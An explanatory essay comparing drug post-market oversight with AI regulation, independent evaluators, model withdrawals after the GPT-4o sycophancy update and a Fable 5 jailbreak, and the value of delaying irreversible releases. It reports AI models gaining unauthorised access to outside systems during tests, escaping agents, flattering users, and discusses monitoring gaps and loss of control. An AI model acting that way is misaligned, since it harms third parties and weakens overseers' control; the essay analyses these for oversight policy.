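| Voluntary commitments | 386 | 79 (20%) |

The FDA correctly reported that 70% of required studies were on schedule, but that figure includes 616 studies that were not yet due to start. Of the other 1,020, 48% were off schedule.

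A late study is not always the company's fault. The FDA measures most studies against their original timetable, even when it has agreed that the company needs more time. It gives trouble enrolling patients for a drug already on sale as an example of an unforeseen delay.

Completion rates are easier to judge from older studies. The FDA required 316 studies in fiscal year 2018. Six to seven years later, companies had completed 112 (35%) to the agency's satisfaction, and another 19 had final reports awaiting a decision. The agency had released companies from 64 because the study was no longer feasible or useful, or because the drug had left the market. The remaining 121 were unfinished, and 75 of those were late.

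Companies had done far better on their voluntary commitments from the same year, completing 69 out of 100. Companies choose which commitments to accept and probably accept the easier ones, while the compulsory studies include trials in children, which often cannot start until there is enough safety data from adults. The difference therefore does not establish that compulsion makes companies slower, but the figures do show that a legal duty does not guarantee a finished study.

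The FDA also depends on companies to report their progress. In 2024 it expected yearly reports on 750 products. It received 583 on time and 66 late, and 101 (13%) did not arrive during the year.

### Accelerated approval and Makena

Late studies matter most under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 in response to pressure from the AIDS epidemic. A drug for a serious condition can go on sale if it improves a surrogate end point or an early clinical result that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial.

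Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how badly promised follow-up can go. The evidence for it came mainly from a trial of 463 pregnant women who had already had one premature baby. In that trial, 36% of the women on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA accepted births before 37 weeks as a stand-in for whether more babies survive and stay healthy. It approved Makena in February 2011 on condition that the company finish a larger trial, PROLONG, which had started in 2009.

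PROLONG took nine years to enrol and follow 1,708 women. American doctors were already prescribing the hormone, so few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo. Most participants came from Russia and Ukraine, and fewer than a quarter from the United States.

The results came out in 2019. Of the women on Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and serious complications in newborns were about as common in both groups. The drug stayed on sale for four more years:

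| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The company announces that PROLONG found no benefit |
| October 2019 | FDA advisers vote 9 to 7 to withdraw approval |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing |
| October 2022 | After a three-day hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval with immediate effect |

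The company argued that women in PROLONG had a lower risk of premature birth than the American women in the first trial, so the drug might still help some high-risk patients. The argument had some basis, since the rate of premature birth on placebo was much lower in PROLONG. But PROLONG differed so much from American practice partly because Makena was already on the American market. Approving the drug first had made the confirmatory trial slower and its result easier to dispute.

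The main loss with Makena was that, for twelve years, women were given weekly injections that probably did nothing for them. The drug's known risks included blood clots and depression, but it did not cause a disaster like thalidomide. It was on sale for eight years before the follow-up produced a result, and for four more before the FDA acted on it. That four-year delay was as long as the one between VIGOR and the withdrawal of Vioxx, even though this time the FDA had a placebo-controlled trial and the legal power to act.

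### What the 2022 law changed

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which addresses both of Makena's delays. To shorten the first, the FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. By the date of approval it must also set conditions for the trial, which can include an enrolment target and dates for each stage. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. Failing to pursue the trial with due diligence is now a prohibited act under federal drug law, so the government can take the company to court.

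To shorten the second delay, the law replaced the old hearing with a quicker procedure. The company gets written notice, a chance to reply and appeal, and a meeting with the commissioner or someone the commissioner appoints. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an advisory committee if none has considered the matter.

The first of these changes is probably the most useful, because a company that has to recruit patients before approval has a strong incentive to recruit them quickly. In the 2024 figures, confirmatory trials were off schedule less often than any other large group of required studies. The new law may have helped, but 32 of the 113 trials were not yet due to begin, and the FDA warns against reading trends into such figures because the set of open studies changes every year.

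### What AI developers must monitor and report

The European Union and California have imposed general duties on the developers of the most capable models. No AI law yet works like accelerated approval for drugs, which sets a deadline for a named study and makes the drug's licence depend on the result.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is strictest with general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of such models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, and keep them secure. Providers must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

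A code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific tasks. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that signs can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories promise to monitor their models after release, to give independent evaluators enough access to do the same, and to send the AI Office a first report of a serious incident by these deadlines:

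| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from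 using their models internally.

That last duty covers models that no customer has used, which drug-style rules would not. The EU's position on such models is less clear, since the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Examples include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The slow harms to mental health that are hardest to trace to a chatbot would seldom qualify. They could qualify under the EU's code, but only once the company had reason to think its model was involved.

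In both places, the deadline starts when the company finds out. A company that searches its logs carefully will have more to report, and sooner, than one that hardly looks. The deadline therefore doesn't limit how long discovery takes, which depends on how well the company monitors. The 15-day rule for urgent drug reports has the same weakness, but drug regulators also receive reports directly from doctors and patients and can search health records themselves. AI regulators have few other sources, so they need some way to check the company's monitoring.

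### Who checks the monitoring

Anthropic has disclosed two failures that show why such checks are needed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one was an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguard classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which the company had not noticed earlier.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which the model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material to show the outside evaluation group METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million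 transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and the company found no further cases as serious.

The evidence had therefore been in the log for about seven months before anyone found it. METR had not yet read the transcripts, so the prospect of a review was enough to lead to the discovery of the missing case. Without that prospect, Anthropic might have gone on believing that its first search was complete.

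In its October review, METR instead assessed whether Anthropic had good grounds for saying that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this conclusion on the claims that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably stop much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

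In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

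METR's review also raised doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. The reviewers had read the company's internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A risk that is low because monitoring works may stay low when the next model is more capable, but if it is low because the model cannot yet do much damage, it will rise as the model improves, and the monitoring will have to improve faster.

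Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's written report and did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. They had started work before Anthropic offered METR closer access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

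That closer access followed a September pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person team from METR had begun work, with company equipment and workspace. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

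Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Two reports that METR published in November show how much a right to redact can matter. Both examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and METR had seen extensive private data for each. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted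 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than publishing nothing, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed. Drug researchers had the same problem with Vioxx while Merck held the unpublished trials.

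OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Two of the four have described their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. The staff will look at models in training, in tests and in use inside OpenAI, and may tell the public about the limits on their work.

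Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists these conditions:

- Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI provides computing power and workspace.
- OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these meaningfully affected its conclusions.
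- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report without redactions.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. The agents that escaped in July and the model that OpenAI paused were both unreleased. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased model, the board committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not tell the public. The ban also keeps the evidence private while a warning could still affect the decision to release.

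Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with doubts about a safety test is unlikely to contact them under that rule.

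OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. It may do so, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

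The main objection to Anthropic's arrangement is also that it is voluntary. Before the details came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, that it had close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Gyges wrote that an auditor with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

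METR severely criticised Anthropic's report in its October review even though the company could have blocked publication, which is some evidence against the charge that METR would be too gentle. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors, and they can order it to change what it does, whereas METR can say publicly that a safeguard is weak but cannot make Anthropic fix it.

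### What a company risks by neglecting follow-up

| Who can act | Largest fine | Power over the product |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, over a missing safety study | $250,000 per violation, rising to $10 million in one proceeding if the violation continues (before inflation) | Can treat further sale of the drug as illegal |
| FDA, over a missing or failed confirmatory trial | Depends on court action | Can withdraw the approval |
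| European Commission, over a general-purpose AI model | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None under this law |
| Embedded assessors | None | None, but they can publish |

The FDA's fines are too small to change the calculation at the start of this section. A company that gains $100 million for each year it delays a trial would still come out far ahead after a $10 million fine. The agency's real threat is to stop sales, but companies know it can hardly do that to a useful drug over one late study, since patients would lose the treatment.

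Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and impose the fines in the table. A 3% fine for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, which is enough to make good monitoring the cheaper choice. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

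The FDA can prove a violation more easily than the Commission because it names the study and sets the dates, so anyone can see when a company has missed a deadline. An AI provider must assess and reduce its risks, but a provider with weak monitoring can argue that it did so adequately. To make the larger fine a credible threat, the Commission would have to specify in advance what a provider must measure, how often and by what date.

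## How quickly a hosted AI model can be withdrawn

The European Commission can now order a provider to withdraw a general-purpose AI model. A provider that hosts the model can comply within hours, but first someone has to notice a fault and decide that it is serious enough to justify withdrawal. OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 and Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 show how long each step can take.

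### The GPT-4o update

The April update made GPT-4o flatter its users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on automated tests of skill and behaviour. A small number of users had also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly raised flattery as the problem.

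No launch test measured flattery, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI therefore had only a few testers' impressions to weigh against good test results, and it launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

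The total response delay was about five days. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update may have reached more people in that time than Vioxx did in five years.

The A/B test had the same weakness as the training because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had begun to reward the model for replies that got a thumbs-up, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. A larger A/B test of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

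Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly cite this case. A weekend of general use revealed a problem that the review had missed, and OpenAI corrected it within two more days. The company then added flattery tests to its launch process, promised to block launches over personality problems, and planned to give some updates an extra trial stage with volunteers.

But OpenAI could have measured this fault before launch. Testers had noticed that something was off, the company had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while, and its published rules for its models already discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI says that launching was the wrong call.

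The case also counts against OpenAI's argument that AI improves in steps small enough to keep surprises small. OpenAI thought this update too subtle to announce in advance. Each change in it had looked beneficial on its own, and the trouble seems to have come from combining them.

The correction was also quick because people could see the fault in an ordinary conversation, as they could not with a slowly growing dependence on the chatbot.

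### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Over the preceding weeks, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to jailbreak the model, or get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour, but Anthropic said at launch that it could probably not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

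Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the news reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

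On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that barred it from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without the government's approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

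On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The dispute over the order

Officials said that the jailbreak gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities and that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of calling the risk minor and refusing to fix it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied this, saying that Anthropic had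 never refused to fix anything and had received no details of the problem.

The government also had a reason unrelated to the jailbreak. Albergotti's source said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic says the White House did not raise Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak and the controls. Because the jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the order, the case is a poor guide to how severe a flaw must be before officials will act.

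Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow, since the jailbreak had led the model to a few minor software flaws that were all already known. It later tested other models on the same material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if such a finding were enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, no developer could release a new model.

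Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but its view has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents.

Some jailbreaks were also public knowledge by then. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's safety documentation for Fable 5 described one that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed within hours. A further jailbreak was a good reason to withdraw the model only if it was worse than those Anthropic had already disclosed, and the government's letter did not give enough detail to tell whether it was.

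On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the finding did not justify a recall. Its case against pausing the model while others checked was weaker, because on that Friday the government had only the company's word that the flaw was minor.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws if Anthropic's tests are right. The classifier therefore probably did more to end the dispute than to reduce the danger.

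### How severe a jailbreak must be

Anthropic said the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria and began work on a common version of the scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
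| Breadth of capability gain | It works for one narrow purpose | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

In a more detailed draft, Anthropic adds the four scores to place a jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 4, where each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they give the jailbreak the lowest level without scoring the rest.

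Amazon's finding would probably get that lowest level if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. Anthropic's own scale conveniently supports its side of the dispute, but the rule is still sensible. If Fable 5 were withdrawn, attackers could still get the same ability from Kimi K2.7, which an order to an American company would not cover.

A drawback of the rule is that the level of "existing tools" keeps rising. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A model that could find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored high, whereas finding it today would score zero because every scanner detects it. That is reasonable for a flaw that defenders have had years to fix, but if one developer released a model with a dangerous new ability, the same ability in every other model would soon score close to zero too, however much harm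 it was doing.

A severity score also doesn't determine the response. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirmed the severity. A mitigation could be a stricter filter, and the announcement gave no score at which the company would withdraw a model.

CNAS comes closer to a rule for recall. It would judge a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works for, whether it works in long autonomous tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain it. The government would then choose a response: a patch, broader changes to the safeguards, access only for users with a verified identity, or an end to public access. But CNAS doesn't say how severe a jailbreak must be to warrant each response.

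*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system similar to CVSS, the standard scale for ordinary software flaws. This and the other scoring schemes concern jailbreaks, so they would not have helped OpenAI decide what to do about GPT-4o, which flattered people who had not tried to get past its safeguards.

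### Deciding and switching off

| Step | GPT-4o update | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From release to the warning that led to withdrawal | 2 to 3 days | 2 days |
| From the warning to the decision | About 1 day | About 1 day |
| From the decision to the end of access | About 24 hours | Less than 5 hours |
| From the end of access to normal service | No gap, because the old version took over | 19 days |

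Anthropic was faster at the technical step because it only had to switch its models off, while OpenAI had to move hundreds of millions of people to another version without interrupting them. The quickest remedy was OpenAI's change to the system prompt, which took effect the same night but only reduced the problem.

Both decisions took about a day, compared with more than four years for Vioxx, but for reasons that will often be absent. OpenAI was reversing an update only a few days old and could restore a version that people already liked. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which would otherwise have stayed online.

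The American government may not be able to act so fast again. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Congress did not design export controls for AI models that people use over the internet, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied the same evening, but another company might challenge such an order in court.

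### What slows the decision

Some business customers that build a hosted model into their products may not know everywhere they use it. After the Fable 5 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every tool that might call the model, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically. Its guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, also warns that a company may have to check a substitute model against its contracts, data rules and testing procedures before using it. A provider that can remove a model in five hours knows, when deciding whether to do so, that the removal may leave its customers with weeks of work.

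Individual users can also become attached to a model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. A safety recall would have upset the same people, though safety was not OpenAI's reason for removing the model.

In April, by contrast, OpenAI had faced little resistance because the rollback restored a version people knew. The longer a model has been in use, the more people will object to losing it. This is a particular problem for harms that take months to appear, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because by the time the evidence is good enough to act on, the users most at risk may be the ones who most want to keep the model.

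Withdrawal also costs the provider money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the government asked it to pull Fable 5, and rivals could pursue its customers while the model was offline. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. A provider can limit the loss by moving customers to an older model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, whereas a drug company may have no other product for the same patients. The share sale also gave Anthropic a reason to settle, since investors would worry that the government might shut off its best product again.

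The lack of agreed triggers caused most of the trouble over Fable 5. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release, while an official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. The two sides had evidently not settled what should happen if someone found a jailbreak after the launch.

They also had no agreed test for returning the model to service. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts believe no developer can build. By the following Tuesday, the talks had reached an impasse.

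How a warning reaches someone who can act on it is often a matter of luck. A researcher without Jassy's access to the White House might have waited much longer for an answer. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for outsiders to report security flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks after the suspension, but only for those related to hacking.

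Clear triggers would make it easier to act on a weak warning because they would reduce the harm from mistakes. Suppose that one warning in ten proves serious and that the government suspends a model each time. Of ten suspensions, one then stops a real danger and nine are false alarms. If each false alarm lasts 19 days, as the Fable 5 suspension did, users lose 171 days of service. If an independent laboratory can clear a harmless finding in two days, they lose 18.

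Two days may be enough to check a simple case. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had confirmed that GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon's report described. CNAS wants the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency to do these checks by reproducing each reported jailbreak and comparing the results with what other models can do. The government could then suspend a model on a plausible warning and restore it automatically after a fixed number of days unless the check confirmed the danger.

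## When irreversible harm makes waiting worth more than learning

OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update in about five days, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's letter. A fast recall limits the damage only if most of it would have come after the recall. A single catastrophe may do all its damage on the first day, and a published method of attack stays public even after the model that found it is shut down. With harms like these, early use may do more damage than the evidence from it is worth.

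### Harm before recall

The rough estimate of harm for one stage of a release left out how bad each case is. With severity included, the harm between the first case and the end of exposure is roughly

*H* = *r* × *N* × *T* × *S*

where *r* is the daily rate of harm per user, *N* is the number of people exposed each day, *T* is the response delay in days, and *S* is the severity of each case. The table compares two invented faults in a chatbot with 100 million daily users. One often gives bad advice that costs the user $10. The other very rarely helps someone cause a disaster that costs $100 billion.

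| | Mild fault | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm | 1 in 1,000 users a day | 1 in 10 billion users a day |
| Average time to the first case | About a second | 100 days |
| Harm done by the first case | $10 | $100 billion |
| Expected further harm if recall takes 5 days | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Expected further harm if recall takes 5 hours | $0.2 million | $0.2 billion |

A recall in five hours instead of five days prevents 96% of the harm from the mild fault but less than 5% of the harm from the catastrophe, because the first case has already done nearly all of the catastrophe's harm. The formula leaves out that first case, from which *T* is measured. Including it gives *S* × (1 + *rNT*). After five days, *rNT* is 500,000 for the mild fault, so the 1 is negligible. For the catastrophe, *rNT* is 0.05, so the 1 is almost the whole sum, and reducing *T* doesn't change it.

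Lowering *r* or *N* still helps. At the rate in the table, the chance of a catastrophe in the first 100 days is 63%. If a review led the developer to cut the rate to a tenth, the chance would fall to about 10%. Releasing the model to a tenth of the users would have the same effect while the limit lasted.

Monitoring can prevent a catastrophe if warning signs come before it. Suppose that 20 people try and fail for each one who succeeds, and that the provider notices every failure and withdraws the model. The chance that a success comes before any failure is 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the withdrawal takes five days, the total risk rises to about 9%, but if it takes five hours, the risk stays near 5%, so speed matters in this case. These estimates depend on the provider noticing the failures, which criminals will try to hide.

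### Death, dangerous knowledge and loss of control

Irreversible harm is harm that neither recall nor compensation can undo, such as death. Recall can still prevent many further deaths when they occur one at a time. Withdrawing Vioxx, for example, protected people who would otherwise have kept taking it. In such cases, the number of victims grows the longer the response takes, as it did with thalidomide. Recall fails when many people die at once, or when deaths continue after the product is gone.

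The spread of dangerous knowledge is harder to stop, because shutting down a model does not erase what people have learned from it. Anthropic and OpenAI recently had to deal with such knowledge. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they had consulted the American government about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

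The companies can still publish the methods later, but could not retract them once published. Waiting gives other organisations time to move to newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, which gives the wait a rough end date.

It also has drawbacks. Outside cryptographers cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are without seeing them, and secrecy may not last, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could too. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it. A theft would spread the knowledge even if no one released a model.

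Anthropic had handled other cryptographic discoveries differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so cryptographers could learn from the published work with little risk that criminals would exploit it.

Loss of control over an AI system would prevent recall more directly, because a provider can switch off a model on its own computers but not a copy that has spread to machines it cannot reach. Harm can also occur before any release. OpenAI's models hacked into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. For loss of control, as for dangerous knowledge, a review just before public release may come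 too late. Review needs to cover the earlier decision of whether to run the model at all, and with what access to the outside world.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of waiting in a debate about nature conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects whose environmental costs were uncertain. Someone who builds on a wild valley today can't restore it after learning what it was worth, but someone who waits can still build later. The extra value of being able to decide with better information is called option value, or quasi-option value in this literature.

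The same argument applies to a product. Suppose a new product would bring benefits worth 10 in its first year. There is an 80% chance that it is harmless and would bring another 50 in later years, and a 20% chance that it would do damage worth 100 in those years. Research during the first year would show whether it is harmless, even if it was not on sale.

| Choice | Recall cannot prevent the later damage | Recall prevents all of it |
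|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + (80% × 50) − (20% × 100) = 30 | 10 + (80% × 50) = 50 |
| Wait a year, then release only if harmless | 80% × 50 = 40 | 80% × 50 = 40 |

Waiting is better than releasing now by 10 if the damage is permanent, but worse by 10 if recall works perfectly. Someone who ignored the research would miss the advantage of waiting, because a year's delay followed by release regardless is worth only 20. Waiting and then using the research to decide is worth 40. The difference of 20 is the option value, which equals the expected damage that the research makes it possible to avoid.

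The same reasoning gives a general rule for a product that would be worth releasing if it passed the review. Waiting pays if

chance of harm × chance that waiting reveals it × share of damage recall cannot prevent × size of damage > benefit lost by waiting

In the example, the left side is 20% × 100% × 100% × 100 = 20, and the lost benefit is 10. If the research would find only half of the harmful products, the left side falls to 10 and the two choices are equal. If nobody learns anything during a delay, the delay has no option value, however severe the possible harm.

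Irreversibility therefore doesn't always justify waiting. If the first year's benefits were worth 25 instead of 10, releasing at once would be worth 45, more than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that the original argument allowed for this. Option value weakens the case for an irreversible step, but the step's benefits may still be large enough to justify it.

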